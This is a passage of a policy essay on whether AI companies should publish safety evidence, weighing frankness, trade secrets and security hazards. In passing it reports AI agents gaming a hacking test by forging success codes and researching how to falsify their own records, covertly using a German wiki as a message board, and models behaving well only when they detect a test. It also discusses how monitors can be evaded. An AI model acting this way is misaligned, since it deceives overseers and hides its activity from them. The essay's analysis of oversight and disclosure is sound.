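The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. In 1993 it agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would reduce the meetings to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in a draft of *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2014). Transcripts of earlier meetings also survived, and most members had not known that anyone was keeping them, so economists can compare how the same committee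 talked before and after the change.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that the change also had a drawback, because members voiced less disagreement once they knew the public would read their words. In the final version of their study, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tested whether members prepared better because they would be judged on what they said, and whether they avoided standing out. Both effects should be stronger in newer members, who still have a reputation to make, so the study compared them with longer-serving colleagues. It found both effects, and a measure of each member's influence on the discussion suggested that better preparation outweighed conformity. In a 2015 summary for general readers, Hansen and colleagues called the resulting debate "better informed, though sterile".

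Risk reports come out within weeks or months, while the events can still embarrass the company, so the pressure to be guarded is probably greater than with these transcripts. But nobody is proposing to publish everything a safety team says in meetings. Keeping a document private also gives limited protection from litigants, since American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents.

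*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, offers a partial solution. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough, and people told to write one will look for reasons to believe it. Redwood Research proposes that companies instead publish the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and questions nobody could settle. Figures and transcripts are harder to make bland than opinions. Redwood Research admits that there could still be strong pressure to play down concerns. Its proposal also includes interviews with employees about their views of the risk, and publication would reduce frankness most in those interviews.

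A company might also stop looking for problems so that it has nothing embarrassing to publish. Redwood Research calls this "burying its head in the sand". Such behaviour is hard to prove. In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had spent weeks using an old German wiki as a message board, in an episode separate from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI rejected claims that its legal team had discouraged employees from investigating the wiki activity, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?*. Redwood Research proposes that outsiders with no stake in the company review how it compiled the report and ask for whatever is missing.

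Those outsiders may also soften their words. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their worry about deterring companies from inviting investigators in future affected decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Two months earlier, METR (2026) disclosed that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication.

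So publication probably makes people less frank, but the central bank evidence suggests that it also makes them prepare better. That looks like a good trade for test results and incident records, but a worse one for a researcher's half-formed doubts, which a sensible rule would let people keep in an internal memo.

### Gaming the published tests

Companies may also train models, deliberately or not, to do well on whatever measures they have to publish. In the Hugging Face incident, the models themselves read a published paper describing the ExploitGym test, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that serve as proof of a successful hack. The paper also led them to believe, wrongly, that a second AI system would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the codes. Much of what they did next, including researching how to falsify their own records, was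 an attempt to fool a checker that OpenAI had not used.

That is a strong reason to keep some things private, such as test questions, answers and the exact scoring method. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need to protect this material as much as companies need to protect their models, and considers cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both.

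The risk that models will be tuned to published tests is a weaker reason to withhold results, or transcripts of tests no longer in use, than to withhold tests still in use. A company can tune a model to its own tests because it wrote them, and hiding them from the public doesn't prevent this. Publishing more evidence would make such tuning easier to spot. When METR measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the answer depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to game the tasks. A reader who saw only a single final score would not know that METR had to choose how to handle those attempts.

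### Whether anyone can use the detail

Most people will never read a technical appendix, and even specialists may struggle with one. Wijk and colleagues had their AI agents write an analysis that ran to well over a thousand pages, and they did not have time to absorb all of it.

But a few readers are enough if they tell everyone else what they find. The people who discovered the German wiki published data on about 18,000 posts with their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, and invited others to analyse it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the data to an AI agent and told the agent to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. The agent found sites that the report hadn't mentioned. A group of volunteers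 later listed at least 14 websites with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

This shows how easy it has become to search a large body of evidence, but the finds should be treated with some caution. Most consist of a handful of posts, much of the material is unconfirmed, and the volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company. AI agents make mistakes when they read evidence for amateurs, just as they did for METR, and amateurs may have less time to catch the mistakes.

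Politicians can use technical detail too. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a passage in METR's report about how the agents had probed the scoring system. He asked why the investigators had received data for only a limited period and whether they had seen the full logs. A one-page summary would have given him much less to ask about.

### Outsiders and regulators

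None of these replies settles whether the public needs the evidence, because companies could give it to a regulator instead. Regulators can demand documents that volunteers will never see, and can keep them secret. Bommasani and colleagues point out that energy companies knew more about climate change than they told policymakers or the public. That is a good argument against leaving the evidence with the companies, but it doesn't show whether informing officials alone would have been enough.

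The German wiki is a better but imperfect test. In its public records, outsiders found something that neither OpenAI's nor METR's final report on the Hugging Face incident had explicitly mentioned. This shows what outsiders can do with raw data, but little about how well they would judge a company's risk report. They also could not see the agents' private reasoning, which they say would probably have revealed much more about the agents' motives. It is also unclear what officials knew. After the story broke, the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress, according to Fortune (2026). If it had, one regulator was informed while other lawmakers and the public were not.

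In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a member of Redwood Research assessed an OpenAI analysis of a training error and mostly agreed with it. OpenAI may have done careful work because it expected outside scrutiny, or the scrutiny may have added little.

The case for publication depends on whether outsiders with the evidence reach better judgements than regulators do alone, or at least catch mistakes that regulators miss. There seems to be no direct study of this for AI, but the AI Office and several independent groups could run one by separately assessing the same full report and then comparing the errors they found.

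## The case for protecting commercial secrets

The company that produces safety evidence bears most of the burden of publishing it. If a company spends a year finding a way to train models that resist manipulation and then describes the method in a risk report, its rivals can use the method without paying for the research. They can then charge less, which gives the company less reason to fund the next year's work. States have protected trade secrets for this reason in industries from fertiliser to soft drinks, according to xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a filing in the company's suit against a California disclosure law.

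The argument is stronger in AI for two reasons. First, companies often make a model safer with the same techniques that make it more useful, so describing a safeguard honestly can reveal how the model works. Second, not every company has a duty to publish, so a company that signed the EU code would be helping competitors that didn't, such as Meta, and getting little in return. A company that publishes too much also can't make the information secret again.

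### What a rival could learn

A rival can use a model's training compute, the number of calculations that went into training it, to estimate how much data the company used. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage of training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word it learns from). Suppose a report gives the compute as 10²⁶ operations, and a rival guesses from the model's speed and price that it uses about 400 billion parameters at a time. The rival can then estimate that the company trained it on roughly 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹), or 42 trillion, tokens. xAI treats the size of its datasets as a trade secret, because a competitor who knows it can work out what its own training lacks. The estimate is crude, since later stages of training also use a lot of compute, but it would still help a rival judge whether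 a competitor is ahead because of more computing power or better methods.

Details about data filtering are more revealing. A company might report that it removed certain virology papers from the training data to reduce the model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. A rival would like to know which papers, how the company found them among billions of documents, and whether removing them made the model worse at ordinary biology. xAI says its data-cleaning methods reveal which data it thinks improves a model most.

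Training methods are probably the most valuable secrets, and a rival doesn't need the full details to benefit. Learning that an approach worked on a very large model saves it from paying to try several that don't. Similarly, if a report comparing two model generations attributed a jump in hacking ability to longer training on coding tasks rather than to a bigger model, competitors would know where to spend their next budget. The jump itself is hardly a secret, because anyone who can buy access to both models can test them.

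Research plans have value for a shorter time. A company that expected a competitor to release a much stronger model in the spring could bring forward its own release or try to hire the people building that model. The EU code lets companies leave such plans out of the public summary.

Most of this concerns how a company builds its models. Someone judging the risk mainly wants to know what a model can do, how often its safeguards fail, what has gone wrong and why the company went ahead anyway. xAI makes much the same distinction. It publishes model cards with test results, for example on political bias, and told the court that such results are far more useful to customers than information about training data. It also objected that the California law doesn't require developers to warn the public about risks or dangers. After making these arguments, xAI would find it awkward to claim that its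 test results are too sensitive to publish.

### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) sets three conditions for a trade secret. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American federal law is very similar, but specifies that the value must come from the information being unknown to someone else who could profit from it.

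A training method known to few employees easily meets both definitions. To show that it takes reasonable steps, xAI lists confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and by time, security alerts and simulated break-ins.

A risk threshold almost never qualifies as a trade secret. Companies publish most of their thresholds, so those aren't secret. An unpublished threshold could be secret, but it would have little commercial value. Knowing that a company adds protections once a model scores above 31% on a virology test doesn't help a competitor build a better model, though it might help the competitor guess when the company will have to delay a release.

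Only some test scores can be commercial secrets. If the model is on sale and the test is public, rivals can run the test themselves, so the score isn't really secret. A score can be secret if rivals can't reproduce it because the test is private, only the company's staff use the model, or the tested version has no safeguards. Whether it is worth protecting then depends on its value to the company. A high score shows rivals what is possible, while a bad score is worth hiding because customers might leave.

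European and American trade secret law may treat a bad score on a safety test differently. A recital of the EU Trade Secrets Directive counts information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business interests or ability to compete. An embarrassing test result might qualify. In the United States, the company would have to show that someone else could profit from knowing the score. A rival's sales team could perhaps use it to win customers, but the claim is much weaker than it would be for a secret method.

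Trade-secret law also protects less than companies sometimes imply. It protects them against people who steal or leak information. The EU trade secrets directive expressly leaves in place any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest, so it doesn't determine whether legislators should write such a rule. The EU code gives companies more protection, because it doesn't define "sensitive commercial information", and the term could probably cover a bad score that no court would call a trade secret.

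### What providers told the EU's drafters

The drafters of the EU code recorded that providers found publishing model reports too burdensome, but they gave no detail about secrets. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, gives more detail. It has no named author, but its arguments are those of a company, or a group of companies, that builds large models.

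The paper's complaints about trade secrets all concern the model documentation form, a list of technical facts that every provider of a general-purpose model would have to record, mainly for officials and for businesses that build on the model. The paper proposed giving ranges for the amount of training data instead of figures to two significant digits, and dropping the description of how a provider generates synthetic data (training data that a computer produces). The drafters had also asked how a model's architecture departs from the standard one. The paper proposed that providers instead describe the main effects of their design choices on the model's behaviour or capabilities.

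That last proposal is good, and it would also work for published risk reports, for instance when a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to follow.

The writers object to the safety chapter's cost and to duties that they say go beyond the AI Act, such as compulsory outside assessment and reports of near misses. They don't object to publishing frameworks or risk reports, although the third draft contained a commitment to publish, and nowhere in their five pages do they say that published safety findings would expose their secrets. Other providers may well have objected to publication, and one unsigned submission is weak evidence about an industry.

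### Cost and the incentive to do safety research

xAI told the court that it would have to find, catalogue and summarise information about every dataset behind every model it had released since 2022, and that the work gets more expensive the older the model is. Risk reports are a different matter, at least in the EU, because the company has to write the full version for the AI Office anyway. What publication adds is mostly editing and legal review. Redaction is a large part of that work, so a company that withheld less might even save some money.

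The argument from incentives is more serious. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related Supreme Court case, warns that disclosure would weaken the incentive to develop new training methods. For safety research, the strength of this argument depends on whether customers pay for the result. Businesses will pay more for an AI agent that attackers can't hijack, so a company that invents a better defence loses sales when others copy it. But few customers pay for a company's method of catching misbehaving agents, so the company loses little when rivals copy it. It may even gain, since a serious accident at one company would probably bring stricter rules for all.

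Secrecy protects the incentive to do safety research that also improves the product. It does less to encourage research that only prevents disasters, where it mainly makes companies repeat each other's work.

### xAI's suit against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data on twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether the developer cleaned it. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a brief summary the next day. The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

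The property argument goes back to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property that the government may have to pay for. The secrets were health, safety and environmental data about pesticides, and Monsanto had a claim only for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality. On that reasoning, a state that announces in advance that companies must publish safety findings about future models probably would not owe them compensation. AB 2013, by contrast, applies retroactively to models released since 2022, which xAI emphasizes.

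On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data transparency law while xAI's case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't identified any. The company had never alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI's lack of detail may be partly due to the difficulty of describing a secret in a public filing, but courts can receive such details under seal.

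xAI came closer on speech. American courts apply one of three standards to laws that compel speech. Under strict scrutiny the state usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny it must show that the law advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The mildest standard covers purely factual and uncontroversial statements about a product, and the state usually wins. Bernal applied the intermediate standard and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually succeed, which wasn't enough to suspend the law.

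Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and wants the mildest standard of review. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours a relaxed one. Both positions have to account for a 2024 ruling in which the same appeals court applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they handled certain kinds of content. Legal Advocates responds that those companies had to reveal opinions on contested political subjects, while AB 2013 covers only facts. That argument holds for training data and would also hold for test results.

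The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited earlier rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). But one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had published no decision by 28 November. Lower-court proceedings are on hold, and developers must still publish their summaries.

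A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the California, New York and Illinois laws on severe risks, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A narrow ruling about trade secrets or vagueness would probably not affect them.

The Supreme Court may rule on this question first. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, is challenging an Oregon law that makes companies explain large price increases. The same appeals court upheld that law in 2025, with one judge dissenting on the speech question, according to the copy of the ruling that PhRMA (2026) filed with the Supreme Court. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views. They hear about 70 to 75% of the cases in which they make such a request, according to Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*. Morgan, a lawyer at the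 Washington Legal Foundation, thinks the Oregon law does the same harm as corporate espionage.

PhRMA has also asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can expect to keep trade secrets at all, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026). If the Court rules that they can't, AI companies could still argue that their industry has never been regulated like medicine, though each new AI law weakens that argument.

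None of this reaches the EU code directly. Companies choose to sign it, so they can hardly complain that it compels them to speak.

### What happened with medicines

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, has dealt with a similar dispute. Drug companies send it clinical study reports, which detail a trial's design, results and side effects. Under EU rules, anyone may request a document that an EU body holds, but the body must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

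PTC Therapeutics went to court to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a study report on Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. MSD did the same for toxicology reports on Bravecto, which kills fleas and ticks on dogs. Both companies asked the courts to presume that such reports are confidential as a whole, because a competitor could use them as a guide to winning approval for its own product.

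The EU Court of Justice ruled against both companies on 22 January 2020, although its Advocate General had advised it to accept the general presumption of confidentiality. The court held that an EU body may rely on such a presumption for some kinds of document but doesn't have to. A company that wants to keep a passage secret must explain specifically how releasing it would do harm, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not just hypothetical. Judge Bernal asked much the same of xAI six years later.

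The agency had planned to withhold some information. Its redactions to the Translarna report included the method for measuring the drug's concentration and references to talks with the American regulator about the trial's design. It also removed plans for future development from the Bravecto reports, but left the findings in both sets of reports. The same approach to AI would mean publishing test scores and withholding training methods and research plans, which is close to the distinction trade-secret law already makes.

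The demand for specific reasons also suits AI risk reports. A company that says a report is commercially sensitive should be able to say which sentence would help which kind of competitor, and how. The EU code, which dropped the balancing test that its second draft contained, doesn't require this. The medicines agency also had the full report and decided on each passage itself, whereas an AI company edits its own summary.

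The comparison with medicine is weaker in other ways, because drug companies keep a good deal of protection after publication. They usually have patents, and for eight years makers of generic copies can't rely on the original trial data to get EU approval. An AI company that publishes a training method often has neither protection, and a competitor can try the method the same week. This is a good reason to treat methods more carefully in AI than in medicine, but it doesn't apply to test results, which a competitor can't build into a product.

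AI companies have more choice about which tests to run than drug companies, which have to run trials before they can sell a drug. Publication is therefore more likely to discourage AI companies from looking for problems.

Despite the two rulings, the AI Office might still be able to refuse a public request for a model report. The AI Act has its own confidentiality article, and EU courts have accepted general presumptions of confidentiality for other documents, such as files from cartel and state aid investigations. The Commission could plausibly claim a similar presumption for model reports.

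### What rivals gain from safety facts

Hardly anyone proposes that companies publish their full training recipes, so the case for commercial secrecy depends on how much a rival gains from safety disclosures that leave out the methods. No one seems to have measured this well. In its motion, xAI discusses its own model cards but gives no example of a competitor that profited from one.

xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had taken trade secrets through eight employees who left xAI to join it at around the same time. A judge dismissed the suit in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), and xAI has appealed. Engineers who change jobs know far more about training methods than any risk report contains, which suggests that published test results reveal little by comparison.

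Disclosure is difficult when a fact about a model is hard to separate from the method used to train it. Even a bare statement that a model's reasoning has become harder to read reveals something to rivals about how the company trains. Only the companies, regulators and a few outside reviewers such as METR can know how many of the withheld passages are like this and how many are ordinary findings.

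## The case for withholding detail on security grounds

Removing the details of a safeguard from a risk report may protect people who have never used the company's products, so this kind of redaction is harder to dismiss as self-interest than one that hides a training method. It is also harder to check, because fully explaining why a passage is dangerous would often reveal the dangerous information.

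Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such detail, since merely knowing that an atomic bomb is possible makes a country more likely to succeed in building one. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because drawing attention to it shows an adversary which of many possible ways to do harm are worth pursuing. An editor can remove data from a report fairly easily, but the summary often still conveys the idea, and even a careful warning draws attention to the danger.

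Bostrom did not estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of information, and he thought that in many cases people should ignore the hazard. So a company can't justify withholding a passage just by showing that it could help someone do harm, since the same is true of a good deal of the material in any chemistry textbook.

### Four ways a safety document could do harm

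A safety document may contain dangerous knowledge. Suppose specialists write test questions about why virus experiments fail, to find out whether a model could coach a beginner. Together, the questions and answers might teach a beginner quite a lot. The company can publish the score and withhold the questions, and most readers lose little. It is harder to avoid drawing attention to a model that might be dangerous. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The public needed to know this, but anyone who wanted such help could also learn which models to try. The companies could hardly have explained the new safeguards without disclosing that risk.

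A document may also describe a safeguard closely enough to weaken it. If a company revealed that its monitor checks only the start of a long conversation, attackers would put their request at the end. Because of this concern, Measure 12.7 of the EU code's second draft kept details of protections against theft out of public copies. An experiment described in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) suggests that the concern is reasonable. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered its articles through their own detector. The articles that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same, but knowing only that a detector exists would help an attacker very little.

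Published details may also end up in the training data of later AI models, since companies train models on text from the web. A model trained on detailed descriptions of safety tests may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Published reports are only one possible cause, since many tests are artificial enough to spot anyway. Some test writers put a unique string of characters in their files so that companies can filter those files out of the training data. That doesn't help if a model can search the web during the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they found the ExploitGym paper.

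Finally, a hostile state may learn from a report what a model can do. It learns little if the model is on sale, because it can probably test the model through an intermediary. But if only the company's staff use the model, the report may be the first public sign that anyone has built such a system, and it shows foreign spies which company to steal from.

These dangers last for different lengths of time. Good test questions may stay dangerous for decades, while a description of a flawed filter is dangerous until the company repairs the filter, and news of a secret capability is sensitive until the model goes on sale. If a company gives only "security" as its reason for a redaction, readers can't tell how long the passage needs to stay secret.

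Hiding information can also backfire. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A visible redaction in a paragraph about a safeguard could likewise draw an attacker's attention. The EU code allows unmarked omissions, which avoid this problem but leave honest readers unaware that anything is missing. Listing redactions by section would be a reasonable compromise.

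### The counterfactual test

The harm of publishing a passage depends on what attackers would have learned without it. Suppose an attack would do damage H, and its probability is p₀ if the company withholds the passage and p₁ once attackers have read it. The expected harm of publishing is then H × (p₁ − p₀). The company should weigh this against what defenders gain from reading the same passage.

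Here is an example with invented numbers. A company discovers a weakness in the filter that stops its model from helping with a certain kind of attack, and other companies' filters probably share the weakness. A successful attack would do $10 billion of damage and has a 0.50% chance of happening over the next year. If the company publishes a full description, attackers who would otherwise have missed the weakness raise that probability by 0.15 percentage points, which adds $15 million to the expected damage. Publication also prompts other companies to repair their filters, which lowers the probability by 0.10 points and reduces the expected damage by $10 million. The net effect is $5 million more expected damage, so the company should withhold the description.

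The answer changes if attackers would probably have found the weakness within weeks, because the description then raises the probability by perhaps 0.03 points. It also changes if the company publishes only a general warning that such filters have a certain type of weakness. Suppose the warning raises the probability by 0.02 points by helping attackers and lowers it by 0.06 points by helping defenders, for a net reduction of 0.04 points.

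| What the company publishes | Damage added through attackers | Damage avoided through defenders | Net change in expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description, which attackers would probably have missed | $15 million | $10 million | $5 million more |
| Full description, which attackers would soon have found | $3 million | $10 million | $7 million less |
| General warning only | $2 million | $6 million | $4 million less |

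A general warning works well because knowing that a problem exists is often enough for a defender to start looking for it. This fits the California report's view that companies can describe risks in general terms without weakening their defences.

The $10 billion in damage doesn't affect which rows are positive. Attackers and defenders are changing the probability of the same attack, so doubling the damage doubles every figure in the table. Shevlane and Dafoe also write that a larger potential harm amplifies the security effects of disclosure in either direction. A company that defends a redaction only by stressing how terrible an attack would be still has to show that publishing the detail would help attackers more than defenders. The size of the damage does matter when the company weighs security against other benefits of publishing, such as letting the public judge its decisions, because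 those benefits don't grow with the damage. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave such benefits out of their framework.

They also explain that publishing does less harm if attackers would have discovered the information themselves or got it from one another. But a researcher should not reason that some other group will soon publish the same thing, since every group could use that excuse. Researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They should also consider less capable attackers, many of whom need help from a published report even if a state's intelligence service may not.

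Readers gain most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it. AI has probably moved this zone since 2020, because a good model can explain a technical report to someone who could not have followed it alone and can help a more skilled attacker find a flaw without the report that describes it.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and a company that wants to redact something can always choose numbers that justify it. The test is still useful because the company must name the attacker, say what that attacker would otherwise have missed, and consider who might have fixed the problem.

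### Secrecy as a defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, provided the key stays secret. Security engineers have since applied this principle much more widely. They assume that attackers will learn the design, and keep secret only something small that they can change quickly. Opening the design to outsiders also lets more people look for mistakes in it.

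People who find flaws in software usually follow a related practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, allows a fixed period, often 90 days, for repairs, and then publishes the flaw. Users learn about it, and the maker can't ignore it indefinitely.

Both practices allow some secrecy. An AI company could follow them by describing the kinds of safeguards it uses, keeping its monitors' exact settings private, and publishing flaws after fixing them. The practices give little support for concealing that a safeguard exists or that it failed in the past.

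Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI researchers could borrow disclosure habits from computer security. They argued that disclosure works well for software because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. They also argued that attackers have a fair chance of finding a software flaw on their own.

Unlike software, locks cannot be updated over the internet, so a published flaw is harder to fix. When a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse, because it would have helped countries build bombs and done almost nothing to protect people from them.

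People who misuse AI often exploit social habits, which are harder to change than locks. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, for example, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise one another. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

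They were writing about research such as language models and their code, shortly after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2. Safety documents are somewhat different. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair a filter once and protect every user, much as it would repair a website. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't update their copies, and the comparison with locks fits better. The type of flaw also matters, because a mistake in one filter is fairly easy to fix, but a general method of talking models out of their refusals may keep working in new variations for years. So coordinated disclosure suits specific flaws in hosted models, and the case for withholding general methods of attack is stronger.

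Shevlane and Dafoe also cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who observed that armies don't publish the locations of their land mines because they have little to learn from outsiders. AI companies can learn a lot from outsiders, as METR's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring system suggest. But the METR reviewer had permission and inside access, so the episode is a better argument for letting outsiders test safeguards than for publishing the details.

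It is hard to find out how often attackers learn anything from published safety documents. They have no reason to reveal that a system card helped them, and a company that noticed might prefer not to disclose it. The ExploitGym paper did help OpenAI's agents, but it was a research paper rather than a company's risk report.

### Chemical plants and bird flu

The US government faced the same choice with chemical accidents. A rule that followed the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to report their worst-case accident to the Environmental Protection Agency, including how far a toxic release would spread and how many people lived within that distance. The agency planned to put the reports online. The FBI and others objected that terrorists could search them for the plants where a release would kill the most people. The agency decided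 to keep the worst-case data off its website, but anyone could still have requested the electronic files under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them.

In August 1999, Congress blocked such requests for a year and told the government to weigh the risk of terrorism against the benefits of public access. The rules that followed in 2000 let people read paper copies in at least 50 government reading rooms, where they could take notes but not copies. Each visitor could see reports on up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, as well as reports on plants that could affect the area where they lived or worked.

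This arrangement made use of the fact that a family wants to know about the plant near its home, while a terrorist choosing a target would want to compare thousands. Environmental groups also wanted to compare plants, so that they could put pressure on the most dangerous ones. The rules made that much harder, and nobody can say whether the rules prevented an attack.

AI risk reports are harder to divide by location, because there are only a few leading companies and readers everywhere need the same reports. Restricting the reports to a reading room would still prevent automated copying into training data, unless a visitor typed up notes and put them online. But it would keep out most of the journalists and researchers who might find mistakes, so it seems a poor model for anything except the most sensitive passages.

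The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was about whether to publish methods. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin did something similar with a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

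That was an attempt to remove the data hazard when the idea hazard was already public, since Fouchier had announced the result at a conference in September. Supporters of full publication said that health officials needed the mutations to recognise dangerous viruses in the wild. The plan was to give the missing details to people with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a workable system for choosing those people or sending them the material, and export controls made it harder to build one. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication.

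In March the board considered revised papers and voted to change its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve to six on Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

The board had new information about both the danger and the benefits when it changed its mind, so the change doesn't prove that its first advice was wrong. The failure to share the details selectively is more instructive for AI, because it left the journals to choose between publishing everything and leaving out information that health officials wanted. An AI company should decide who will receive the full version of a report before it starts to redact the public one.

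### The White House's confidential framework

For security reasons, the American government recently made the rules for examining AI models secret, as well as the results. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the companies and the government would choose together. The order classified the process for measuring a model's hacking abilities, but not the framework.

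The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that just because things are unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to ...". Officials presented the text to selected companies that week. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies largely relied on memory.

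Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, so other people have made most of the public case for secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that a detailed public test of hacking ability could help malicious actors assess and improve their own systems. A Semafor columnist sees the framework mainly as a way to give the government a head start on new cyber weapons and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. There are also good reasons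 to withhold particular parts. If the threshold were public, a company could train a model to score just below it, and thieves could use a list of trusted partners to work out where else to look for a powerful model.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that defenders of the secrecy have also said the document is still evolving. That is a weak reason, since the EU published successive drafts of its code and AI companies regularly revise their public frameworks.

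The main critics accept that some details may need to stay secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking for the framework's standards, requirements and structure. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some portions for national security. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) proposes publishing the definitions and evaluation criteria, with narrow restrictions on anything that could help with a cyberattack.

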